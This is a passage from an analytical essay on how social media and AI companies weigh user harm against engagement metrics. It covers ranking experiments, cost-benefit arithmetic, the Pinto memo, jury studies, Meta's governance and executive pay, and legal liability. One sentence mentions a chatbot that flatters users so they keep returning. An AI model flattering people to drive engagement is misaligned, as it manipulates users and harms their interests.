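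The largest public experiments of this kind came from the same partnership as the 2020 deactivation study. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists two that appeared in the journal Science in July 2023. In one, researchers showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months instead of a ranked feed. These users spent much less time on the services. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both services. In the other, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Neither change had a significant effect on polarisation.

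These findings support Meta's claim that its feed is not a main cause of polarisation, at least over three months. But neither experiment tested the changes that Facebook's staff had proposed. Showing the newest posts first removes the optimisation target, along with the parts of the ranking formula that push down low-quality material. The integrity teams wanted to keep a ranked feed and change what it rewarded. Like other tests on a share of users, these experiments also could not measure any effect on what publishers and political parties post.

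The project's arrangements also drew criticism. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, explained that Meta paid for the research but the outside academics took no money from the company. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Wagner still called the result "independence by permission", because the work depended on Meta's willingness to take part. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, doubts that anyone could repeat it, because Meta's attitude has changed so much since the project began in 2018.

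Another Meta-backed experiment, published in 2026, removed untrustworthy content from people's feeds for three months. This was about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, or roughly 1%, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. Such a small change was unlikely to alter political attitudes formed over decades, so a weak result would be poor evidence of how the feed as a whole affects people.

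Outsiders can study ranking without a company's permission. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and readers said these made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, users saw less hostility but possibly more content they already agreed with.

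This is a direct test of the complaint Facebook's researchers made about their company's feed, though on another platform and without a measure of lasting harm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, went further by using a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. People's feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw less hostility and colder when they saw more. The effect was small, but it came from a change in ranking alone, and X had no control over the study.

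### How much evidence should a company need?

Some researchers believe the evidence already justifies action. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, present seven lines of evidence and conclude that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, a summary of their work, argues that the debate stalls while people wait for "definitive proof".

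No single amount of proof suits every decision. A company can make two mistakes: it can change a harmless product, or leave a harmful one alone. Acting is worthwhile when

chance that the finding is right × net harm avoided > chance that it is wrong × cost of acting needlessly.

If ignoring a true finding would do nine times as much damage as acting on a false one, a company should act once the finding has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the reverse is true, it should wait until the chance is above 90%. The usual test of statistical significance doesn't account for either kind of damage. The Instagram result from 2020 fails that test after correction, so scientists should not treat it as established, but it is still a strong reason for a company to run a further experiment on young women.

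Companies usually have options between closing a service and doing nothing. After the Mercury pilot, Meta could have redesigned the study, tested one feature or published the result with its caveats. A new study would have cost little compared with the harm it might have revealed, so even weak evidence justified one. Meta can fairly say that the 2020 election project was such a study, and a better one, but that project focused on politics and left out teenagers, and its results on mood appeared only in April 2025.

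By the same reasoning, a company needs little evidence to adjust a feed's weights, because it can try the change on 1% of users and undo it within days. Keeping all teenagers off a service would require much stronger evidence. In Instagram's own survey, about half of the girls who had felt lonely said the app helped, and they would lose that help needlessly if the finding of harm were wrong.

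## How do companies weigh harm to users against the metric?

A company that believes a finding of harm still has to decide how much of its target to give up in order to reduce that harm. In its simplest form, the rule is to approve a change if

effect on the target + weight × harm prevented > 0

The weight is how much of the target the company would give up to prevent one unit of harm. A change that causes harm counts as preventing a negative amount.

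In an example with invented numbers, a platform with 100 million visits a day tests a fix to its feed. The fix reduces visits by 200,000 a day and prevents 50,000 bad experiences, such as incidents of bullying.

| Visits the company would give up to prevent one bad experience | Value of the harm prevented, in visits | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −200,000 | Refuse |
| 2 | 100,000 | −100,000 | Refuse |
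| 4 | 200,000 | 0 | Either |
| 6 | 300,000 | +100,000 | Approve |

The repair breaks even if preventing one bad experience is worth four visits (200,000 ÷ 50,000), or 40 cents if each visit brings in 10 cents of revenue. A company that accepted these figures and refused the repair would implicitly value preventing a bad experience at less than 40 cents.

If a company gives harm a weight of zero, no finding about harm can change its decision. Even if researchers showed that the repair prevents five million bad experiences instead of 50,000, the total would still be −200,000. Better evidence matters only if the weight is above zero or if the harm eventually reduces the target itself.

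Under a guardrail metric, harm counts against a change only when it exceeds a set limit. If the platform forbids any change that adds more than 60,000 bad experiences a day, a product team can make a change that adds up to 60,000 without penalty, but no gain in visits can justify adding more. Because the guardrail applies only to changes that make things worse, it doesn't reward teams for repairs, and harm already in the product can stay there. Companies can also put a guardrail on the target metric, as Zuckerberg did with MSI.

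### Why harm counts for less in practice

Platforms give harm some weight. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most put substantial weight on quality measures, such as scores for clickbait or spam, although this appears to reduce engagement in the short run. They do this partly because they hope to keep users in the long run and partly to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and some also have ethical reasons. But harm is at a disadvantage in these decisions because it is much harder to measure than activity.

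A large test records what millions of people do, so within two weeks it can detect a 0.2% drop in visits. Effects on well-being appear only in surveys, which few people answer. Suppose a change lowers well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, a third of the average improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a company would need about 39,000 completed surveys from each group. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of the MSI feed with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Even a survey of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

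Executives may see a precise estimate of lost visits beside "no significant change" in well-being, and treat an uncertain harm as no harm. An internal Facebook document from 2020 called measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Narrower questions work better. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that a company can reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers, but will find it quite difficult to raise their general well-being.

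Short tests can also miss slow effects. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it. Harm to sleep or friendships may take even longer to appear, and the company has no agreed rate for converting that harm into visits or dollars.

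Some of the harm also falls on people the test does not track. Someone who shares a cruel post counts as an active user, while the post's victim may be in the other test group or not on the platform at all.

Short-term team goals make the problem worse. If a fix lowers visits at first and its benefits appear only after a year, a team with a six-month goal will report only the drop. Competition pushes companies to focus even more on the short term. OpenAI, for example, set its end-of-year goal for daily users under heavy pressure from rivals.

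### The case for keeping a target

People may use a ranked feed more because they value it. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and these users spend substantially less time on the service and return less often. In Twitter's experiment, which began in 2016, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. People can leave at any time, so if they keep returning to a ranked feed for years, an executive has some reason to think that it serves them. The argument is weaker for people who say they use a service more than they want to.

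Replacing the metric can also cause harm. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, users with chronological feeds saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users. These results support keeping some kind of ranking, which can push down poor content, but they do not support any particular weight on comments or reshares.

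A repair is harder to justify when the evidence that it works is weak. In the invented example, if the repair has only a 50% chance of working, the expected number of bad experiences prevented falls to 25,000. To break even, the company would then have to value preventing each one at eight visits, twice as many as before.

Executives may also fear that rivals will take the users and expose them to the same harm. That could happen, but it would cancel only part of the benefit. Suppose one visit in 20 involves a bad experience, and all 200,000 lost visits go to a rival with the same rate. The rival's users would have 10,000 more bad experiences, leaving 40,000 prevented overall. Preventing a bad experience would then have to be worth five visits, rather than four, for the change to break even. The rival's rate would have to be five times as high to cancel the benefit completely. The argument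 is much stronger against closing a service, because then all of its users might move to the rival.

None of these arguments justifies giving harm to users a weight of zero. They are about how much harm a change would prevent and what users would lose, and a company can put its best estimates of both into the formula.

### When longer measurement changed the decision

Google discovered that its short tests of search advertising were misleading. Showing more advertisements raises revenue at once, but people who see poor ones may learn to ignore advertisements in general, which Google's engineers call "ads blindness". An ordinary A/B test mixes this slow change with the immediate effect of showing different advertisements.

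*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated users' immediate response to advertisements from what they learnt over time. For about three months, one group of users saw a changed set of advertisements while another saw the usual ones. Google then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learnt in the previous months.

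This method gives no result until the experiment ends, so the engineers added a daily comparison. Each day they showed the changed advertisements to a new selection of users who normally saw the usual ones. These users and the long-exposed group saw the same advertisements that day, so any difference in their behaviour showed how far long exposure had changed people's habits.

A gradual change in how users respond to advertisements can reverse an early result. Suppose extra advertisements raise clicks by 10% at first, but users then become 12% less willing to click. Clicks end up at 1.10 × 0.88, or about 97% of the original level, so a change that looked profitable after two weeks eventually loses money.

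Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) reported in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked. Google acted on this research by changing the auction that decides which advertisements appear, in 2011, to give more emphasis to users' satisfaction after a click, and by cutting the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut in advertisements was good for both users and the business. The team also built a model to predict long-term effects from short tests, so that later decisions would not each need three months.

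Facebook found a similar reversal with notifications. In an experiment lasting more than a year, described by Sigerson and colleagues, it sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the comparison group. Instagram later reduced notifications without the initial drop in use. Its older model favoured notifications that people were likely to click, even if they would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reported that a newer model, which favoured notifications likely to bring in people who would not otherwise have opened the app, sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

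When YouTube pushed down videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. Within three months, it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

A worse product can also look better for a while. Poor search results make people search more, which raises a search engine's share of queries in the short term, according to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper on Microsoft's research site. When Microsoft worsened the results on its Bing search engine for an experiment, users put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

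Reversals make good stories, and the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that published work overstates how common they are. Long experiments also lose data on people who quit, so the users a change hurt most may be missing from the final comparison.

### Do companies act mainly when the harm reaches their own numbers?

In the cases above, the company itself stood to lose clicks, visits or watch time. Google had a reason to reduce annoyance even if it put no weight on annoyance itself, because annoyed users clicked on fewer advertisements.

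The feed example can include this effect. Suppose that one in every 100 bad experiences would have made someone quit, and that each person who stays makes another 300 visits. One day of the repair keeps 500 people, who make 150,000 future visits. This reduces the net loss from 200,000 visits to 50,000, and the break-even weight from four visits per bad experience to one. If two in every 100 would have made someone quit, the repair produces a net gain of 100,000 visits, and the company should approve it even if it gives bad experiences a weight of zero.

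Much of the record fits this pattern. For example, Facebook quickly adjusted MSI where it was reducing daily users, and Instagram decided to leave like counts visible by default.

Exceptions include Facebook's removal of the downstream MSI term for civic and health posts and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But Facebook's change covered only a small part of the feed, and OpenAI was already facing public criticism over its agents. Neither case shows how much a company would give up to prevent a harm that outsiders cannot see and that does not drive users away.

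Harms that don't drive users away are the hardest test of a company's intentions. A girl who feels worse about her body after using Instagram may keep opening it because her friends are there. Someone may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. A longer experiment would not help these users, because the company would still count them as loyal after a year. It has to measure the harm separately and give it its own weight.

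### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous example of a company putting a price on harm is a 1973 Ford memo, which Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) publicised. The magazine accused Ford of waiting eight years to make cheap improvements to the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions, because a cost-benefit analysis found that "it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner".

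The figures are real, and Mother Jones (1977) printed them:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the modification | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

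But Ford wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule, not to decide what to do about the Pinto. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. As WardsAuto summarises his findings, the memo dealt with American vehicles in general and with fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. It did not compare the cost of a redesign with the cost of paying victims in court. The heading of the table that Mother Jones printed mentioned a rollover test.

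Schwartz's correction means that the memo is poor evidence of why Ford built the Pinto as it did. But the car was still judged unsafe. In 1978 NHTSA concluded that its fuel system was defective, and Ford recalled 1.5 million vehicles.

The memo's arithmetic still shows how much can depend on the price put on a death. With the other values unchanged, the modification breaks even at about $689,000 per death, more than three times the figure Ford used. Accounts differ on where Ford's $200,000 came from. According to WardsAuto, the memo priced a life because federal regulators did so. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) traces the figure to typical court awards for a death, which mainly replace the family's lost income.

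The economist Viscusi argues that a company should instead use what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 10,000 workers receives an extra $910 a year for accepting a one in 10,000 chance of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this figure at the time of his article. In 1973 prices, it is a little under $2 million. People in 1973 were poorer and might have paid less for safety, but the value could have been less than half that and still have justified the modification.

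A General Motors memo from the same year is closer to what people believe about Ford's. In it, the engineer Edward Ivey also valued a death at $200,000, and calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. He added that a human life was "really beyond value, subjectively". Lawyers for people burnt in a Chevrolet Malibu later argued that moving its tank would have cost $8.59 per car. That is more than Ivey's estimated benefit of $2.20, but when Viscusi repeated the calculation with $7 million per death, the benefit rose to $77 per car.

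### How jurors react to a written trade-off

The jury in the Malibu case awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In the best-known Pinto case, jurors had awarded $125 million, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The plaintiffs used the rollover memo to portray Ford as callous, although the crash was a rear-end collision.

Viscusi wanted to know whether jurors were punishing companies for bad analysis or for doing any analysis at all. In the first experiment, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), almost 500 people eligible for jury service read one version of an account of a fatal car accident. The company had not installed a safer electrical system that would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. In every version, a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000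 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi describes a follow-up that tested two more versions on 206 people.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as in court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
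| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

NHTSA's standard of $3 million per life entitled the company to refuse a modification that cost $4 million per life saved. Yet the company that followed this standard received the largest penalty, ten times that of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, arguing that jurors who had seen a figure of $3 million felt that the punishment had to exceed it. The jurors also took little account of the cost of the safety measure. When the company had done no analysis, the median award was the same whether saving a life would have cost $1 million or $4 million.

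The mock jurors answered individually, from short descriptions, whereas a real jury hears days of evidence and argues about it. With about 100 people per version, the fall from 85% to 76% could be due to chance, though the differences in the median award are much larger. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, Robert MacCoun wrote that the result should not surprise anyone after the Pinto controversy. But he described that controversy as Ford deciding against an $11 change to each Pinto because of the analysis, nine years after Schwartz had shown that the memo was about something else. Some of the mock jurors may have had the same mistaken account in mind.

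Unfortunately, a company's lawyers could conclude from these experiments that it is safer not to calculate the value of preventing harm. A platform that refused the feed repair without comment would be valuing the prevention of each bad experience at less than 40 cents, but if an employee wrote that figure down, a plaintiff's lawyer could read it to a jury. Fear of this can also discourage the research needed for the calculation. The last row of the table suggests a better defence, which is to keep a record that also shows when the company accepted a loss to make its product safer.

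Viscusi thinks that General Motors learnt to stay silent, though he acknowledges that nobody has proved the connection. The company told its staff to avoid the word "defect". In meetings they practised the "GM nod", in which everyone agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it. The company did not repair a faulty ignition switch until a recall in 2014, and its 315-page investigation of the failure mentions no economic analysis of safety. Such an analysis would have favoured a recall on the figures then public, because thirteen deaths valued at $9.1 million each come to $118 million and the recall would have cost about $100 million.

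## What can executives and directors decide, and what do they answer for?

Researchers who find a harm can usually only recommend a change, and a product team can reject it without giving a reason by leaving it out of the next plan. Instagram's researchers could not hide like counts on their own, and OpenAI's Model Behavior team did not have the final say on HH.

Changes meant to reduce harm can also need more approvals than other changes. Facebook's "Eat Your Veggies" process, for example, required four departments to agree. If each department independently approved 80% of proposals, 41% would pass all four.

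A proposal that would lower the main metric usually goes to the chief executive, as Facebook's proposal on reshares did. He often judges it from a summary written by people who remember how he reacted to the last one. Zuckerberg reportedly asked staff not to bring him another proposal like Sparing Sharing, which gave them a reason to drop such ideas before he saw them. Béjar avoided this filtering by emailing his survey results directly to Zuckerberg.

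### How pay shapes what reaches the top

Employees have less reason to pass on bad news if it threatens the goals that determine their pay. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the formula for senior executives' 2025 bonuses:

bonus = eligible salary × 200% × company performance percentage

A committee of Meta's directors set the company performance percentage at 115%, so an executive with a salary of about $1 million received a bonus of about $2.3 million. The committee had approved four priorities, including "Make progress on societal issues related to our business", but gave them no weights or numerical targets. Meta explains the 115% by citing a 22% rise in revenue, 3.58 billion daily users in December, new wearable products and the rebuilding of its AI programme, but gives no result for societal issues.

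Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy firm, asked Meta's board to study whether it could tie executives' pay to child safety. In its *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), the firm argues that a discretionary bonus without objective measures cannot support any particular priority. The board replied that its compensation committee had considered all four priorities, including societal issues, and was best placed to decide on pay.

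Executives would weigh a child safety bonus against much larger rewards. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, received a share award worth about $22 million in 2025, payable over four years. If a quarter of his $2 million target bonus had depended on child safety, he would have had $500,000 at stake. A 2.3% fall in Meta's share price would reduce the value of that share award by about the same amount. According to Proxy Impact, in March 2026 Meta offered executives further awards of up to $900 million, which pay in full only if the company's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031.

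Zuckerberg recommends the other executives' pay to the committee, so an executive who brings him an unwelcome finding is telling someone who influences their pay. He takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or new shares. Tying bonuses to child safety would therefore not directly affect him, even though, according to the states, he rejected the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters.

### Founder control

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gives him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of all shares. Someone who held all the Class B shares could outvote everyone else with just over 9.1% of the company's shares, so Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his shares and keep his majority.

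A board of directors can legally overrule or dismiss a chief executive. But Meta's directors stand for election every year, and Zuckerberg's votes alone can decide who wins. The Nasdaq stock exchange does not require a "controlled company" like Meta to have a mostly independent board, but Meta has chosen to have one, and it classes every director except Zuckerberg as independent. The board's audit and privacy committee oversees work on young users' well-being, along with the company's accounts, tax, cybersecurity, generative AI and privacy. The committee has three members. It started work in June 2025 and met five times that year.

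The board says the share structure lets management focus on the long term. This is a reasonable argument, since a founder whom nobody can dismiss is free to accept lower engagement for years to reduce a harm. Zuckerberg accepted a loss of time spent on Facebook in 2018. But the structure also means nobody can overrule him if he keeps a harmful target.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the voting results from its May 2026 annual meeting. In *Meta AGM Results*, the corporate governance newsletter corpgov recalculated them without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he had voted them all with the board.

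| Shareholder proposal | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate on the platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights checks | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Most of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg favoured equal voting rights, but those shareholders cannot get them without his agreement. They also could not remove John Elkann, a director who had attended fewer than 75% of his board and committee meetings. He won only 44.6% of their votes but kept his seat.

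The child safety proposal would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, so founder control does not explain its defeat. Earlier child safety proposals did better, winning between 54% and 59% of independent shareholders' votes each year from 2021 to 2024, according to Proxy Impact. The firm adds that investors have long wanted Meta to publish figures and targets for child safety, which it still has not done. Perhaps investors want to see the figures but prefer to leave pay to the board. Support for reporting on hate also fell, from 14.6% of all votes in 2025 (Business Wire, 2025) to 6.6% in 2026. All these proposals were requests, so even a majority would not have forced Meta to act.

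### What directors and officers owe the company

Meta is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide many of the leading American cases on directors' duties. Under the business judgment rule, these courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. A shareholder who shows only that the decision turned out badly will lose. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

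Directors also have a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. According to the National Law Review, directors must set up a system that brings problems to their attention and respond to "red flags" indicating misconduct. To win a lawsuit over this duty, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting it.

In January 2023 the Delaware judge Travis Laster applied the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and taking part in it. Laster explained in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that a board depends on its officers for timely information. *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023), by the law firm O'Melveny, describes the officers'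 duty as comparable to the directors', and as a clarification of Delaware law rather than a break with it. Officers are responsible mainly for their own areas, so a head of product who hid serious warnings about the product from the board could be in breach.

The McDonald's shareholders still lost. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because, as JD Supra explains, the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest bad faith in how the board responded to the warnings. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2023), the claim against Fairhurst then failed as well, because it belonged to the company and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue him.

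The oversight duty protects the company rather than its users. Laster wrote in the March opinion that directors and officers cannot act loyally if "they consciously ignore evidence that the corporation is suffering" or will suffer harm (quoted in The D&O Diary, 2023). A teenager's distress matters under this duty only if it may also hurt the company, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost users.

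Delaware law does not protect a deliberate decision to break the law, even a profitable one. The likely result of a shareholder suit therefore depends heavily on whether the harmful practice is legal:

| What happened | Likely position under Delaware law |
|---|---|
| The board learnt that a legal feature made some teenagers unhappy, discussed it and kept the feature. | The business judgment rule protects the decision. |
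| The board had no system for hearing about breaches of child safety law. | Shareholders may have a claim if they can show bad faith. |
| An officer knew of serious breaches in their own area and hid them from the board. | The company may have a claim against the officer. |
| The board knew that the company was illegally collecting young children's data and let it continue. | Shareholders have their strongest claim. |

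Most of the decisions about feeds, filters and chatbots resemble the first row. An executive who reads a finding, weighs it against the metric and keeps the target has made a business decision, even if it was a poor one. To challenge it, shareholders would usually have to show that the target broke a law or that the people deciding had a personal conflict of interest. The recent consumer and injury verdicts against Meta make it easier to argue that a target broke the law, because a board that has lost such a case will find it harder to claim it saw no legal problem.

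### The Facebook privacy suit

One shareholder oversight case against Facebook's leaders reached trial. It concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Shareholders filed the first complaint in April 2018, according to PPC Land. They argued that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations, despite Facebook's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They also said that Facebook had overpaid in its $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

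The trial began on 16 July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), it was the first trial of Caremark claims. The two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). They settled for $190 million, less than 3% of that sum, and the court approved the settlement in 2026.

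Insurers are paying the $190 million settlement to Meta rather than to individual investors (Insurance Journal, 2025), because the suit was a derivative case, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement, or $57 million, plus expenses, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more closely, adopt a code of conduct for directors and make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems.

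The settlement shows that an oversight claim can produce a large payment and changes in how a company is run. But the litigation ended after seven years without a ruling on what the directors knew or whether they had acted in bad faith. The FTC agreement had also created specific legal obligations on privacy, so the shareholders could argue that the board had ignored violations of them. Shareholders suing over Facebook's feed weights would lack that advantage, because no similar order specified how much Facebook should reward an angry comment.

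### When does silence mislead investors?

US securities law also lets shareholders sue over what a company says, rather than how it treats users. A company generally does not have to publish every internal finding, but investors can claim damages if it made a false statement or made a statement misleading by leaving out a fact. They must also show that the misstated or omitted fact was important to investors, that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the deception caused their losses.

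If Instagram had said nothing publicly about body image, its internal survey would have given investors little to sue over. The survey would have been evidence against Instagram if it had told investors that its research found no harm to girls. Vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, are harder to challenge because they are hard to prove false.

A warning about the future can also mislead. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its data when it already knew about Cambridge Analytica's misuse. According to BLB&G (2024), the law firm representing investors who sued, a federal appeals court recognised that a company may mislead people by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. The US Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2024. By the same reasoning, a company risks misleading investors if it warns that its product "could" harm teenagers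 after its researchers have told executives that it does.

Haugen's disclosures led to another suit, which BLB&G filed in November 2021. The lead investors are an Ohio public pension fund and the Danish fund PFA Pension, which later co-sponsored the proposal on child safety and pay. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had relied on cherry-picked claims and had alleged no facts showing an intent to deceive, according to Law Street Media's *Meta Urges Dismissal of Investors’ ‘Facebook Files’ Securities Fraud Suit*.

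In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed part of the suit and let the rest continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The surviving claims mainly concerned Instagram's effect on children. Courthouse News reports that the judge compared Mosseri's public statements about teenage girls' mental health with the company's extensive internal research. At this stage a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true, so she did not find that Mosseri or Meta had committed fraud.

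These suits compensate people who bought shares at an inflated price, not people the product harmed. A company can reduce its legal risk from these suits by fixing the problem or by saying less about it.

### Senior managers under the UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes some senior managers criminally liable, but mostly for withholding information. Ofcom, the regulator, can send a company an information notice, a legal demand for documents or data. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 103* (2023), the notice can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for complying. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), that manager commits an offence if the company fails to comply and they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

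When the law was still a bill, the campaign group Global Partners Digital (2023) wrote that a manager could be fined if the company failed to provide information, and imprisoned for up to two years for falsifying or destroying it. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) called this form of individual liability "highly unusual".

An executive who read a study linking an app to poor sleep among teenagers and decided to change nothing would not commit an information offence by that decision alone. But if Ofcom then demanded the study and the company destroyed it, a named manager who had not tried to stop the destruction could face prosecution.

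The Act goes a little further in some cases. The law firm RPC writes in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* that the Act does not create "wholesale criminal liability" for directors. But managers can be liable if a company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect, and failing to meet a child safety duty can be an offence. For a ranking decision, Ofcom must generally first have found a breach and ordered the company to correct it.

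### Would more personal liability help?

Supporters of personal liability want executives to have something of their own at stake. Damages often don't achieve this. Insurers, for example, paid for the Facebook privacy settlement, and Meta has agreed to cover certain personal liabilities that Zuckerberg might face over its payments businesses abroad. But insurance cannot remove the threat of prison. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, senior officers can already be prosecuted for neglect under health and safety law.

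The main risk of penalising executives is that they will protect themselves by avoiding research that might find harm. Suppose an executive must pay $1 million only if a study finds harm and they keep the feature anyway. If they intend to keep it and think the study has a 30% chance of finding harm, their expected penalty is $300,000 if they commission the study and zero if they don't. The executive may also ask staff to discuss the problem without writing it down, as General Motors' employees learnt to do.

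This problem is smaller if the law also punishes executives for failing to find out what a careful person would have discovered. But courts would then have to decide how much research was enough, and executives might order studies mainly to prove they had been careful. They might also remove useful features on weak evidence.

The UK's information offences avoid some of these difficulties. A court can decide whether a manager took reasonable steps to hand over a document more easily than whether a comment should have had a weight of 2 or 10. The offences make it legally risky to hide existing research, but they don't give a company a reason to do more research and may even discourage it, since Ofcom could demand the results.

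## What happens to the research and the researchers after a damaging finding?

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal published Instagram's findings on body image, Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top executives about the company's research on social issues. "Recent events have made me consider whether we should change our approach," he wrote. New Mexico obtained the email for its lawsuit against Meta, and it became public in early 2026. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a report by The Verge, quotes much of the email and several replies.

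### The email of September 2021

Zuckerberg thought Meta was worse off for studying problems that its rivals ignored. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and as far as he knew, it had nobody reviewing content and no way to report messages in iMessage. He wrote that Apple treated people as responsible for their own behaviour, so it had no collection of studies on the drawbacks of its approach, which had "worked surprisingly well for them". YouTube seemed to "bury its head in the sand" on purpose, he wrote, while Twitter and Snap might lack the resources for such research. Meta also reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which he said made the problem look worse on its platforms.

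He had a point about reporting, since a company that searches for abuse will report more of it than one that doesn't, whatever the true amounts. The comparison with Apple is weaker, and YouTube is a closer one. AppleInsider objected that a public social network is very different from private messaging. iMessage does not rank strangers' posts, so Apple had no feed-ranking target whose effects it could study.

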